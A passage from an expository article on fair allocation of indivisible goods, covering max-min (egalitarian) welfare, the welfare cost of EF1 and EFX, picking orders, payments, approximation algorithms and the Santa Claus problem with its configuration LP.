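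When all the agents have the same valuation, each agent's maximin share equals OPT, because both are the largest value that the least valuable bundle in a partition can have. An allocation that gives every agent a fraction α of her maximin share therefore also reaches α times OPT. When valuations differ, OPT can be slightly lower than every agent's maximin share. Feige, Sapir and Tauber constructed an instance with three agents and nine goods in which each agent's share is 40 and OPT is 39. OPT is always at least three quarters of the smallest share, because some allocation gives every agent at least three quarters of her maximin share. OPT has no upper bound in terms of the shares, since in the example with valuations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both shares are 0 and OPT is 1.

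### The price of EF1

EF1 allocations always exist, so one can ask how much egalitarian welfare is lost by requiring EF1. Celine and colleagues derived the following bounds on the price of EF1 and related properties, for *n* agents with normalised valuations. An allocation is balanced if the agents' numbers of goods differ by at most one. In a round-robin allocation, the agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good, in the same order every round.

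| Property | Price is at least | Price is at most |
|---|---|---|
| EF1 | *n* − 1 | 2*n* − 1 |
| Balanced | *n* | *n* |
| Round-robin, best order | *n* | 2*n* − 1 |
| Highest product of values, two agents | 1.754 | 2 |
| Highest product of values, three or more agents | infinite | infinite |
| Highest sum of values | infinite | infinite |

The lower bounds for EF1 and balance come from one family of instances. Suppose three agents divide a house and 100 coins, and each agent's values add up to a million. Agent 1 wants only the house. Agent 2 values each coin at 100, agent 3 values each coin at 1, and both place the rest of their value on the house. The best allocation gives agent 1 the house, agent 2 one coin and agent 3 the other 99, so OPT is 99. This violates EF1, because agent 2 would envy agent 3 even after one coin was removed from agent 3's pile. EF1 requires the two of them to hold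 about equal numbers of coins, so agent 3 gets at most 50, and the price is 99/50. A balanced allocation must also give agent 1 about a third of the 101 goods, which leaves agent 3 with at most 34 coins and raises the price to 99/34. With more coins the two prices approach 2 and 3, and with more agents like agent 2 they approach *n* − 1 and *n*.

Although the instance is extreme, its cause is common. An agent who gets little value from each good needs many goods to catch up, and EF1 forbids this if somebody else wants those goods too. Celine and colleagues note that EF1 can reduce egalitarian welfare by a larger factor than it reduces the sum of values, where the loss is only a factor of the order of √*n*. They find this surprising because egalitarian welfare looks like the fairer objective. It is less surprising given that other agents' values can make up for one agent's loss in a sum but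 not in a minimum.

The upper bound for balance has a short proof when *n* divides the number of goods, *m*. Start from an allocation that achieves OPT and let each agent keep only her best *m*/*n* goods, or all of them if she has fewer. Nobody had more than *m* goods, so each agent keeps at least 1/*n* of her value. The surplus goods then go to agents who have fewer than *m*/*n*. A similar counting argument works when *n* does not divide *m*.

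For EF1, Celine and colleagues prove the upper bound by constructing a picking order for each instance. They start from an allocation that achieves OPT and set aside the best good in each agent's bundle, *n* goods in all. The agents trade these goods among themselves until no trade would help anyone without hurting someone else. Envy over these goods then cannot form a cycle, because the agents in the cycle could pass their goods along it and all gain. The agents can therefore be ordered so that each comes after everyone she envies, and this is the picking order.

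Now the agents pick from all the goods in that order, round after round. Each agent's first pick is at least as good as the best good in her optimal bundle, because no one ahead of her prefers her reserved good to their own. At most 2*n* − 1 goods have gone when she makes her second pick, so that pick is at least as good as the 2*n*-th best good in her optimal bundle. Likewise, her third pick is at least as good as the 3*n*-th best, and so on. Her first pick is therefore worth at least 1/(2*n* − 1) of the best 2*n* − 1 goods in that bundle, and each later pick is worth at least 1/*n* of the next *n*. She ends with at least 1/(2*n* − 1) of the bundle's value. The result is also EF1, because each agent likes each of her picks at least as much as anything the others pick after it, so removing another agent's first pick ends any envy she has of that agent.

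The exact price of EF1 within this range is unsettled for three or more agents. For two agents it is 1, so requiring EF1 loses no welfare. Eckart and colleagues report Plaut and Roughgarden's theorem that, for two agents with normalised additive valuations, the leximin rule always produces an EFX allocation. This rule maximises the smallest value and then, among the allocations that tie, the next smallest. EFX is stricter than EF1 because removing any one good that the envious agent values from the other bundle must eliminate the envy.

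This follows from a cut-and-choose argument. Suppose agent 1 would still envy agent 2 if some good she values were removed from agent 2's bundle. Moving that good to agent 1's bundle makes both bundles worth more to agent 1 than what she had. If agent 2 then chooses between them, agent 2 gets at least half of the total and agent 1 does better than before, so the original allocation was not optimal.

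An arbitrary EF1 allocation can be far worse than the best one, and the rule that maximises the product of values is a good illustration, since it always produces an EF1 allocation that wastes nothing. Consider three agents whose values each add up to 60,000:

| | Good *a* | Good *b* | Good *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 19,700 | 300 | 40,000 |
| Agent 3 | 59,697 | 3 | 300 |

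Agent 1 has to get *a*. If agent 2 gets *b* and agent 3 gets *c*, both have 300, and OPT is 300. If they swap, they have 40,000 and 3. The swap raises the product of their values from 90,000 to 120,000, so the product rule selects it, and the worst-off agent gets a hundredth of OPT. Celine and colleagues show that more extreme numbers make this fraction as small as one likes.

This cannot happen with two agents. In an optimal allocation the better-off agent has at least half of her total value, because otherwise both agents would gain by swapping bundles. The product rule can therefore give her at most twice as much as the optimal allocation does, and because it maximizes the product of the two values, it cuts the other agent's value by at most a factor of two. The loss can come close to this limit. For example, if agent 1 values three goods at 578, 422 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 422,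 238 and 340, then OPT is 578, but the product rule gives agent 1 the first two goods and agent 2 only the third, worth 340, which is a loss of a factor of 1.7.

Nobody can yet say in general how much requiring EFX lowers the best achievable outcome for the worst-off agent, because nobody knows whether every instance has an EFX allocation. According to *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026), existence for additive valuations over goods has been proved only for up to three agents or three types of agent. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation and Two Compatible* (2026) adds further special cases, including four agents with at most nine goods.

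EFX allocations exist when there are at most three more goods than agents. For *n* agents and *n* + *c* goods, with *c* between 0 and 3, *The Cost of EFX* (Lim, Neoh and Teh, 2026) shows that the price is at most 1 + *c* for any number of agents. An allocation with positive egalitarian welfare gives every agent at least one good, so no agent has more than 1 + *c* goods. Each agent can keep her best good, which is worth at least 1/(1 + *c*) of her bundle, and the paper shows how to hand out the remaining *c* goods without breaking EFX. When *c* = 0, the price is exactly 1. The loss in the house-and-coins example therefore requires many goods.

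### Picking in an order fixed in advance

The guarantee of 1/(2*n* − 1) depends on choosing the picking order after seeing the values, but an organiser usually announces the order first. For this case, Celine and colleagues study the balanced orders described earlier, which are exactly the orders that always produce EF1 allocations.

Every such order has an infinite price when compared with the best allocation, as in the earlier example where agent 1 picks first and takes the only good that agent 2 wants. The example extends to more agents if each additional agent has a good that only she wants. The price is still infinite when the order is compared with the best picking order, because letting agent 2 pick before agent 1 would achieve OPT. The comparison therefore has to be limited to orders with the same first round.

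If the rival orders need not be balanced after the first round, the price of every balanced order is min{*m* − *n* + 1, *n*}. The *m* − *n* + 1 term arises because an agent's first pick is the same under both orders, and a rival order can give her at most *m* − *n* further goods, none worth more to her than the first. When there are at least 2*n* goods, her later picks under the balanced order limit the loss to a factor of *n*.

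An instance with three agents and six goods reaches this limit. The agents pick in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Agent 1 wants only the first good, agent 2 wants only the second, and agent 3 wants only the third, fourth and fifth, which she values equally. After the first round, agents 1 and 2 want nothing that remains, but they have to pick, and they take the fourth and fifth goods. Because of these forced picks, agent 3 gets only one of the three goods she wants. An order that also gave her the fourth and fifth turns would have secured all three.

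If the competing allocations must also be balanced, the price falls to min{⌈*m*/*n*⌉, ⌊log₂ *n*⌋ + 1}, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. With 1,000 agents and plenty of goods, the price is 10, compared with 1,000 when they need not be balanced.

The logarithm comes from a doubling argument. Let L be ⌊log₂ *n*⌋ + 1. Celine and colleagues prove that an agent's second pick under one balanced order is at least as good as her (L + 1)th pick under any other with the same first round, her third is at least as good as her (2L + 1)th, and so on. Each pick under the first order is therefore at least as good as each of L picks under the second. Suppose the claim failed for some agent in some round. Then, earlier in that round, another agent must have taken a good she preferred. But that agent had better goods available under the second order, so others must have taken those too. Each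 step back through a round of the second order doubles the number of missing goods. All of them must have been taken in a single round of the first order, in which at most *n* − 1 other agents took one good each. After L steps, more goods would be missing than those agents could have taken.

Maximin share guarantees, unlike these prices, differ between balanced orders. With three agents and seven goods, four of the 18 balanced orders that begin 1, 2, 3 guarantee every agent half of her maximin share, while six, including round-robin, guarantee only a third. The orders with the best guarantee include those in which the agent who picks last in the first round picks first in every later round. Balanced alternation, which Harvard Business School uses to allocate courses, reverses the order every round and has the worst guarantee whenever there are at least 3*n* − 1 goods.

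For agents with identical valuations, these guarantees are also guarantees against OPT, and round-robin never gives the worst-off agent more than another balanced order does. This ranking can reverse when valuations differ, even if the agents agree on which goods are better. Suppose agent 1 values four goods at 8, 7, 5 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 7, 6, 4 and 3. Round-robin leaves the worse-off agent with 9, while the apparently fairer order 1, 2, 2, 1 leaves the worse-off agent with 8.

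### Proportionality with payments

With payments, proportionality no longer depends on whether the goods divide evenly. Feldman and colleagues show that no proportional mechanism with payments guarantees any positive fraction of OPT in general, but that one achieves the full OPT when valuations are normalised. Both results rest on mean efficiency, their condition for suitable payments to exist, which requires the sum of the agents' values for their own bundles to be at least the average of their totals V₁, …, Vₙ.

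The condition is necessary because the payments cancel. Proportionality requires each agent's net value for her own bundle to be at least her average net value for all the bundles. Summing these *n* inequalities puts each payment on the left side once and on the right side *n* times with weight 1/*n*, so the payments drop out and the remaining inequality is mean efficiency.

It is also sufficient. If we charge each agent the difference between her value for her own bundle and Vᵢ/*n*, or pay her when the difference is negative, every agent has a net value of exactly Vᵢ/*n*. Under mean efficiency, the charges add up to zero or more, so each agent values the average bundle, net of its charge, at no more than Vᵢ/*n*.

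For normalised valuations, Feldman and colleagues choose, among the allocations that achieve OPT, one with the highest sum of values. We can draw an arrow from agent *i* to agent *j* if *j* values *i*'s bundle more than *i* does. The arrows cannot form a circle, because passing the bundles along the circle would raise the sum without lowering the minimum. So some agent, say Jo, has no arrow pointing to her, which means she values no bundle more than its owner does. The owners' values therefore sum to at least Jo's total value for all the goods. Since everyone has the same total, this is also the average total, so the allocation is mean-efficient.

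Without normalisation, the argument proves only that the sum is at least Jo's own total, which may be far below the average. It fails for this reason in the earlier example with totals of 1 and 11, and Feldman and colleagues construct similar instances for any number of agents.

In the normalised version of that example, agent 1 wants only *a*, and agent 2 values *a* at 10/11 and *b* at 1/11. Agent 1 gets *a* and pays 1/2, while agent 2 gets *b* and receives 9/22. This allocation achieves OPT, which is 1/11. Agent 2's bundle is worth only 1/11 to her, but the payment raises her net value to 1/2, the same as agent 1's. Most of her net value is money, which OPT does not count. The payments also make normalisation a stronger assumption, because the values are now the amounts agents would pay, and equal totals mean that everyone would pay the same amount for all the goods. Heirs with different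 savings are unlikely to meet that condition. The payments are designed for a planner who already knows the values, so they do not give agents a reason to report their values honestly.

For chores, which agents want to avoid, Feldman and colleagues prove a much better result without normalising. A proportional mechanism can keep the largest workload within 3/2 times the smallest possible, and no proportional mechanism can guarantee a smaller factor. Their mechanism sometimes gives two agents' chores to one of them and leaves the other idle. This is harmless when the aim is to limit the largest workload, but with goods, leaving an agent with nothing reduces the egalitarian welfare to 0.

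## Computing the optimum when goods have arbitrary values

If a planner knows everyone's true values and the goods can be split, the best allocation is easy to compute. The planner looks for the largest number *t* for which some fractional allocation gives every agent a value of at least *t*. For additive agents, this is a linear program that standard methods solve quickly even with thousands of agents and goods.

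If the goods must stay whole, every fraction has to be 0 or 1, and the problem becomes NP-hard even for two agents with identical values. Suppose both value five goods at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. OPT is 15, half of the total, because 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4. Deciding whether an arbitrary list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is a classic NP-hard problem. *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* (2026) proves that finding OPT stays NP-hard with many agents even if the goods come in only three types and all agents rank the types in the same order.

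These results concern the exact optimum, which can be much harder to compute than an approximation. *On Allocating Goods to Maximize Fairness* credits Gerhard Woeginger with fast algorithms that come as close to OPT as one likes when the number of agents is fixed or when all agents have the same values. The difficult instances have many agents with different values.

### Rounding a split allocation

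One approach is to solve the linear program that allows goods to be split, then round the fractions to whole goods with as little loss as possible. Bezáková and Dani use this approach to guarantee every agent at least OPT minus the largest value of a single good. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (Chekuri, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes the argument's two steps.

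The first step removes cycles from a drawing in which a line joins each agent to every good she holds any part of. For example, if Ann and Ben each hold part of a clock and part of a rug, the lines form a cycle from Ann to the clock, to Ben, to the rug and back to Ann. Ann hands Ben a little of the clock, and Ben hands back just enough of the rug to keep his total value unchanged. If Ann loses, they trade in the opposite direction, and because values are additive she gains what she would have lost. They continue until one of them runs out of the good they are handing over, which removes a line and breaks the cycle. In a longer cycle, each agent passes part of a good to the next.

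Without cycles, the drawing consists of separate trees. The planner picks one agent in each tree as its root and gives every good to whichever of its holders is closest to the root. Each agent then receives in full every good she held a part of, except possibly the one between her and the root. She started with at least OPT, because splitting goods can only raise the optimum, so she ends with at least OPT minus her value for that good.

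The rounding also shows why the guarantee is useless when one good matters a lot. In the example where agent 1 values goods *a* and *b* at 60 and 40 and agent 2 values them at 90 and 10, the best fractional split gives agent 1 all of *b* and a third of *a*, and agent 2 the rest of *a*. If agent 2 is the root, she gets *a* and the result is optimal, with values of 40 and 90. If agent 1 is the root, she gets both goods and agent 2 gets nothing. This is consistent with the guarantee because agent 2 loses only one good, even though that good was her whole share.

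Choosing better roots would help here but not in general. When two heirs want one piano, the linear program assigns half of it to each, but any rounding leaves one of them with nothing.

Bezáková and Dani also found an algorithm that guarantees a fraction of OPT. It gives each agent one good so that the smallest value any agent receives is as large as possible, which is a matching problem that computers solve quickly. As in the argument about the price of EFX, if OPT is positive, an agent in an optimal allocation has at most *m* − *n* + 1 of the *m* goods, so her best good is worth at least 1/(*m* − *n* + 1) of her bundle. Giving every agent her best good from that allocation would therefore guarantee each of them at least OPT/(*m* − *n* + 1), and the algorithm's matching does at least as well. With ten agents, the guarantee is a third of OPT when there are twelve goods and about a thousandth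 when there are a thousand.

### Why half of OPT is a barrier

No fast algorithm guarantees more than half of OPT unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check also has a fast algorithm. Bezáková and Dani proved this by encoding a known hard problem as a problem of dividing goods, following an approach that Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos had used for scheduling.

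Suppose a travel company has *k* guides, *k* drivers and *k* buses, and a list of workable teams, each with one guide, one driver and one bus. The company wants to choose *k* teams that use every person and every bus exactly once. Deciding whether such a choice exists is called the three-dimensional matching problem, and it is NP-hard.

Each team on the list is now an agent. Each driver and each bus is a good worth 1 to every team that includes it and 0 to the others. The remaining goods are vouchers. For each guide, there is one voucher fewer than the guide has teams, so a guide on seven teams has six vouchers. Each voucher is worth 2 to any of that guide's teams and 0 to the others.

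If the company can choose *k* suitable teams, every agent can have a value of 2. The chosen teams take their drivers and buses, and the others take the vouchers. Conversely, suppose every agent has more than 1. The values are whole numbers, so every agent has at least 2. For each guide, at least one team has no voucher, so it must have both its driver and its bus. There are therefore at least *k* teams without vouchers, and together they hold at least 2*k* drivers and buses. Only 2*k* drivers and buses exist, so there are exactly *k* such teams, one for each guide, and no two of them share a driver or a bus. These are the teams the company wants.

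OPT is therefore 2 if a suitable choice exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. An algorithm that always reached more than half of OPT would give every agent more than 1 in the first case, so the company could use it to find out whether a suitable choice exists.

*On Allocating Goods to Maximize Fairness* shows that the barrier remains even if only two agents want each good and both value it equally. It also gives a fast algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to half of OPT whenever at most two agents want each good, even if they value it differently. Together, these results settle the question for this case. The algorithm uses a better linear program than the one for split goods.

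### The configuration linear program

The program for split goods is too optimistic because it counts half a piano as half the value of a piano. Bansal and Sviridenko's configuration LP avoids this by assigning whole bundles. Boehmer and Huang (2026), in *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus*, set it out as follows. Fix a target value T. A configuration for agent *i* is a bundle worth at least T to her, and the program chooses a weight x(i, C) ≥ 0 for each agent *i* and each of her configurations C, subject to two conditions:

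- each agent's weights add up to at least 1;
- for each good, the weights of all the configurations that contain it, over all agents, add up to at most 1.

Let T* be the largest target for which such weights exist. An allocation that achieves OPT satisfies the conditions with weights of 0 and 1, so T* is at least OPT. The integrality gap is the worst-case ratio T*/OPT. The program has too many variables to list, one for every possible bundle, but Bansal and Sviridenko showed how to solve it quickly to any desired accuracy.

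When two heirs want one piano, any positive target requires each of them to have a weight of 1 on bundles that contain it. These weights add up to 2, but there is only one piano, so T* is 0, the same as OPT. In the example with goods *a* and *b*, both agents need *a* for any target above 40, so T* again equals OPT, while the program that allows goods to be split gives 60.

The half-of-OPT result for goods that two agents want relies on T*. Suppose that an agent's most valuable good is only partly hers in the solution of the configuration LP. Then some configuration that she uses does not contain it, and that configuration is worth at least T*. All the goods she holds a part of are therefore worth at least T* plus the value of her best one. *On Allocating Goods to Maximize Fairness* proves that one can always hand out such goods whole so that each agent gets at least half the total value of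 the goods she holds a part of, not counting her best one, which is at least T*/2.

The gap can be large when many agents may want each good. Suppose a university assigns rooms and desks to a dean, ten professors and each professor's ten students. The dean values any of the ten professors' offices at 10. Each professor values her own office at 10 and each of her students' desks at 1. Each student values her own desk at 10, and each group of ten students has one spare desk, which they all value at 10.

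The dean must have an office, so one professor loses hers and has to live off her students' desks. Only one student can move to the spare desk, so the professor can take only one desk without leaving a student with nothing. OPT is 1. But the configuration LP accepts a target of 10:

| Agent | Weight 9/10 on | Weight 1/10 on |
|---|---|---|
| Each professor | her own office | all ten of her students' desks |
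| Each student | her own desk | the group's spare desk |

The dean puts a weight of 1/10 on each of the ten offices, which is the share the professors have given up. The ten students in each group together use up their spare desk. Every condition holds, and the gap is 10. If there are *k* professors with *k* students each, and the values of 10 are replaced by *k*, the gap is *k* and the number of agents is *n* = 1 + *k* + *k*², so the gap grows like √*n*. Bansal and Sviridenko first showed that the gap can be this large.

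The instance depends on a desk being worth much more to the student than to the professor. If each good is worth the same to everyone who wants it, the gap never exceeds a constant.

### Trading running time for accuracy

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, found a fast algorithm that always comes within a factor of O(√*n*) of OPT. This removes the last logarithmic term from a series of earlier bounds. No algorithm whose guarantee is proved by comparison with the configuration LP can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

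Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna had already passed this limit in *On Allocating Goods to Maximize Fairness* with a different linear program. For any fixed ε > 0, their algorithm finds an allocation within a factor of about m^ε of OPT, ignoring logarithmic terms, in time m^O(1/ε), where *m* is the number of goods. Many papers write this factor as n^ε, some because they use *n* for the number of goods. A smaller ε gives a better guarantee but a longer running time.

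The algorithm guesses a value M for OPT and simplifies the instance until it has two kinds of agent, as in the university example. Some agents, like the dean and the students, need one large good worth M. The others, like the professors, have one large good reserved for them but would accept a specified number of small goods instead, all equally valuable to them. Goods worth at least about M/m^ε count as large, since an agent who gets only one of them is within the target factor. To make an agent's small goods equally valuable, the algorithm groups them into classes whose values differ by at most a factor of 2 and counts only one class. At least one class contains enough of the value of her optimal bundle that this loses a factor of order log *m*.

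Next, the algorithm reserves one large good for as many agents as it can. Anyone left over, such as the dean, is a terminal. If M is no larger than OPT, the goods can be reassigned to satisfy all the terminals. Agents who receive unreserved goods release their reserved ones, which go to other agents who release theirs, and so on until a large good reaches each terminal. These moves form trees, with a terminal at the root and unreserved goods at the leaves. Every professor-like agent in a tree needs at least m^ε small goods to replace her large one, so the tree widens by roughly that factor at each layer. A tree with many more than 1/ε layers would therefore need more agents than exist. Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna cut the trees down to 8/ε layers, which worsens the approximation by another constant factor but keeps the linear program used to find the trees to a size of m^O(1/ε).

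Unlike the configuration LP, their program also records on whose behalf each good moves. Suppose the program releases a tenth of a professor's office for the dean. It may then use at most a tenth of any single good to do so. But the professor needs a tenth of each of her ten students' desks, and each of those tenths requires a tenth of the same spare desk. Together they would use the whole spare desk, ten times what the rule permits, so the program rejects the solution that the configuration LP wrongly accepts.

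Even this program has a gap of order √*n* on some instances with many layers, so Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna round its solution in phases. Each phase produces a reshuffle in which every terminal gets a large good, but some goods go to two agents at once. Resolving these conflicts gives a new set of reservations with far fewer terminals, and the algorithm solves a new program for it. After a limited number of phases, the algorithm either finds an acceptable allocation or proves that M is larger than OPT and tries a smaller guess.

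The achievement is theoretical because the theorem applies only if m^ε is at least (log *m*)⁸, which is over a billion for a million goods. At such sizes, the guarantee is weaker than what giving every agent a single good would guarantee.

In November 2026, Boehmer and Huang still gave a factor of this ε-power type as the best known guarantee and 2 as the best known limit, which leaves a wide gap. A fast algorithm might always reach half of OPT, or none might reach any constant fraction. The Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna algorithm comes within a factor that is a power of log *m* if it is allowed quasi-polynomial time, here m^O(log m / log log m), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If a much larger factor were NP-hard to achieve, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which most computer scientists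 doubt. The true limit for fast algorithms may still be well above 2, but a proof that it is as high as √*n* seems unlikely.

There has been similar progress on a special case, the max-min degree arborescence problem, which asks for a branching tree whose inner nodes all have many children. *Distributed Santa Claus via Global Rounding* (2026) describes this problem as capturing much of the general difficulty. Bamas and Rohwedder found an algorithm for it whose approximation factor is only a power of log log *m*, again in quasi-polynomial time. They could not rely on the configuration LP alone because it has a large integrality gap even in this case.

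### Valuations that are not additive

Under a submodular valuation, a good adds no more value to a bundle than it would add to any smaller bundle contained in it, so a second piano can be worth less than the first. With m goods, such a valuation may assign a different number to each of the 2^m bundles, so the full table is too large for an algorithm to read. Algorithms instead use value queries, each of which returns the value of one bundle.

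Bamas, Morell and Rohwedder (2024), in *The Submodular Santa Claus Problem*, obtained the same trade-off for valuations with diminishing returns as was known for additive valuations, a factor of m^ε in time m^O(1/ε), where the best earlier algorithm had a factor above √*n*. Their linear program combines the layers of Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna with configurations. It has exponentially many variables and constraints, which would normally make it too large to solve. But each layer contains smaller copies of the same problem, so they solve it recursively.

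Much better results are possible when every good is worth at most a small fraction of OPT to every agent. In this case, Chekuri and colleagues guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e − ε of OPT, about 63 per cent. They extend the cycle-removing argument by treating an agent's share of a good as the probability that she receives it. Her value is then her expected value when she receives each good independently with that probability.

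When Ann trades a little of the clock for a little of the rug, her gain is at least the sum of the two separate effects, because the rug is worth at least as much to her once she is less likely to have the clock. One of the two directions around a cycle therefore still leaves nobody worse off, and the trades can continue until the cycle breaks. This gives a submodular version of Bezáková and Dani's guarantee, in which the loss depends on the value of single goods.

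Chekuri and colleagues reach the same 63 per cent for any fixed number of agents, without assuming that the goods are small. An earlier algorithm did this less efficiently. No algorithm that makes a reasonable number of value queries can do better with submodular valuations, but the planner can get as close to OPT as desired when valuations are additive. *Submodular Max-Min Allocation under Identical Valuations* (2026) guarantees 40 per cent of OPT for any number of agents who share one submodular valuation.

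Subadditive valuations are more general still. They require only that two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values, so a good may add little until the agent has another that goes with it. Chen and colleagues extend their factor of √*n* to this class, where the best previous factor was 2*n* − 1. Their algorithm uses demand queries, in which an agent is given a price for each good and reports which bundle it would buy.

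The algorithm solves the configuration LP and separates the agents' configurations into single large goods and bundles of small ones. It assigns the large goods by a random matching that follows the weights in the solution, then distributes the bundles, minus any goods already taken. The matching could take goods that many bundles need, but if a good has a total weight of 0.9 as a large good, the LP allows the bundles that use it as a small good a total weight of at most 0.1. The goods that the matching is most likely to take are therefore the ones that the bundles use least. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole loss to the matched goods, of which there are at most *n*.

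They also prove that, for this class, an algorithm that asks at most n^D queries, for a fixed power D, cannot guarantee a factor better than a constant times √(n/ln n), however much it computes between queries. This leaves a gap of a factor of √(ln n) between the limit and the guarantee above. The limit applies even to valuations that are always the highest of several additive ones, a much narrower class, and to instances with at most about 5 per cent more goods than agents. It holds even though the agents answer truthfully, because the valuations are too complicated to learn from a limited number of queries.

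Even with just two subadditive agents, guaranteeing more than half of OPT requires a number of demand queries that grows exponentially with √*m*.

### What a little advice buys

The general additive problem becomes much easier if the algorithm is given a few true facts about an optimal allocation. *Trusted Advice for Scheduling on Unrelated Machines* (Schieber, Shachnai and Tamir, 2026) studies algorithms that consult an all-knowing adviser once and must then find the rest of the allocation themselves.

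Suppose the adviser reveals who gets each large good, meaning each good worth more than a small fraction ε of OPT to its owner. The algorithm fixes those assignments and solves the linear program for the remaining goods. Each agent then loses at most one small good in rounding, so choosing a small enough ε brings the result as close to OPT as desired.

A much weaker hint still gives half of OPT. The adviser names the agents who receive at least one good worth half of OPT or more, without revealing which goods. One such good is enough for each agent on the list. The others receive only goods worth less than half of OPT each, so losing one of them in the rounding still leaves at least half. This hint is one bit of information per agent, yet it reduces the factor from m^ε to 2. Much of the difficulty of the general problem therefore lies in deciding which agents should get one large good and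 which should get many small ones. The same choice arises with the professors at the university.

Schieber and colleagues prove that, with the same advice, guaranteeing more than half of OPT remains NP-hard, even if only two agents want each good and value it equally. A different threshold might allow a better guarantee. If the advice named the agents who receive a good worth more than 80 per cent of OPT, their proof would rule out only guarantees above 80 per cent. But their algorithm would then guarantee just 20 per cent, because an agent not on the list could lose a good worth nearly 80 per cent of OPT.

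A planner without an adviser could run the algorithm on every possible list of agents and keep the best result. This is manageable for twenty agents, which give about a million lists, but two hundred agents give more than 10⁶⁰. Predictions from past data might replace the adviser, but they could be wrong. For the reverse problem of finishing all jobs as early as possible, Baba, Bampis and Mitropoulos have an algorithm that comes close to the optimum when its predictions are right and stays within a factor of 2 of it when they are wrong. Schieber and colleagues know of no such algorithm for egalitarian welfare.

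## The Santa Claus problem: goods with one fixed value for those who want them

In the restricted case of the Santa Claus problem, each good has one fixed value, and every agent values it at either that amount or 0. This rules out differences like the one in the university example, where a desk was worth ten times as much to a student as to a professor. Fast algorithms guarantee almost a quarter of OPT in the restricted case, however many agents there are, whereas no known fast algorithm guarantees a constant fraction of OPT for arbitrary values.

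A small instance, modelled on one in *On (1, ε)-Restricted Max-Min Fair Allocation Problem* (Chan, Tang and Wu, 2016), shows that the restricted case is still hard. Four children share six presents. The scooter and the drum are worth 10 each, and the other four are worth 1 each.

| | Large present wanted | Small presents wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | scooter | puzzle, book |
| Bo | scooter | ball, kite |
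| Cleo | drum | puzzle, ball |
| Dov | drum | book, kite |

Either Ada or Bo has to go without the scooter, and either Cleo or Dov has to go without the drum. The two children who go without each want two small presents, and whichever two children they are, they both want one of the same presents. One of them therefore gets at most 1, and OPT is 1. If the presents could be split, every child could have half of everything on her list, which is worth 6. The configuration LP, which assigns whole bundles fractionally, gives a much closer bound. Its highest feasible target, T*, is 2, because each child can put a weight of 1/2 on the large present and 1/2 on the pair of small ones. The integrality gap, the ratio of T* to OPT, is therefore 2 here. No known restricted instance has a larger gap.

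The proof with guides, drivers and buses, which shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than half of OPT, uses only goods of this restricted kind. Chan and colleagues show that the proof works for any two values if the larger is at least twice the smaller.

### Matching agents with bundles

Suppose a planner wants to give every agent at least *t*, where *t* is some fraction of T*. A good is large if it is worth at least *t* and small otherwise. An agent who gets a large good needs nothing else, and any other agent needs a bundle of small goods worth at least *t*. Only minimal bundles matter, meaning those that would fall below *t* if any one good were removed. A minimal bundle of small goods is worth less than 2*t*, because removing any good leaves less than *t* and that good is also worth less than *t*.

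The planner now has a matching problem. In an ordinary matching, each agent gets one good she wants, and Hall's theorem states that this is possible exactly when every group of agents wants, in total, at least as many different goods as the group has members. Here each agent needs one acceptable bundle, and the chosen bundles can't overlap. This is a matching in a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two points. Each edge joins an agent to all the goods in one of her acceptable bundles.

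Deciding whether such a matching exists is NP-hard in general, but in 1995 Penny Haxell found a condition that guarantees one. As stated by Davies, Rothvoss and Zhang (2018) in *A Tale of Santa Claus, Hypergraphs and Matroids*, if bundles contain at most *k* goods, then everybody can have a bundle unless there is a group of *c* agents and a set of at most (2*k* − 1)(*c* − 1) goods such that every bundle acceptable to anyone in the group contains a good from the set. When *k* is 1, the condition reduces to Hall's theorem. When bundles have three goods, a group of ten agents violates the condition only if some set of at most 45 goods includes one from every bundle acceptable to any of them.

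The first constant factor came from a different approach. Bansal and Sviridenko's algorithm had an approximation factor of order log log *n* / log log log *n*, which grows extremely slowly with the number of agents *n*. They also showed that a constant factor would follow if it were always possible to choose one bundle per agent and let each agent keep a fixed fraction of her bundle without overlaps. Uriel Feige proved that it is, though with a huge, unspecified constant, and Haeupler, Saha and Srinivasan later turned his proof into a fast algorithm. Arash Asadpour, Feige and Amin Saberi applied Haxell's method directly and got a factor of 4.

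### Growing an allocation by exchanges

Jansen and Rohwedder (2018), in *A note on the integrality gap of the configuration LP*, describe in detail the procedure of Asadpour, Feige and Saberi, which serves one more agent at a time. Suppose Ann has nothing yet, while others already have a large good or a minimal bundle of small ones. The procedure picks an acceptable bundle for Ann. If all its goods are free, she takes it. If Ben and Cal hold some of them, their bundles block Ann's, and the procedure records it as a planned bundle for her.

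The procedure then looks for a new bundle for Ann, Ben or Cal that avoids every good in the plans and in the bundles blocking them. If it finds one for Ben whose goods are all free, Ben moves to it and gives up his old bundle, which leaves Cal as the only obstacle to Ann's plan. The procedure then drops any plans it made after Ann's, since Ben's old bundle may have been the reason for them. If another agent holds goods in the bundle it finds for Ben, that agent joins the search too. The plans and the bundles blocking them form a tree that starts at Ann, and the procedure continues until a chain of moves frees enough goods for her.

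A counting argument shows that the procedure never gets stuck when *t* is a quarter of T*. Suppose it did. The goods in a planned bundle that nobody holds are worth less than *t*, because the bundle is minimal, and each bundle blocking it is worth less than 2*t*. Every planned bundle has at least one blocking bundle, so the small goods in the tree are worth less than 3*t* per blocking bundle.

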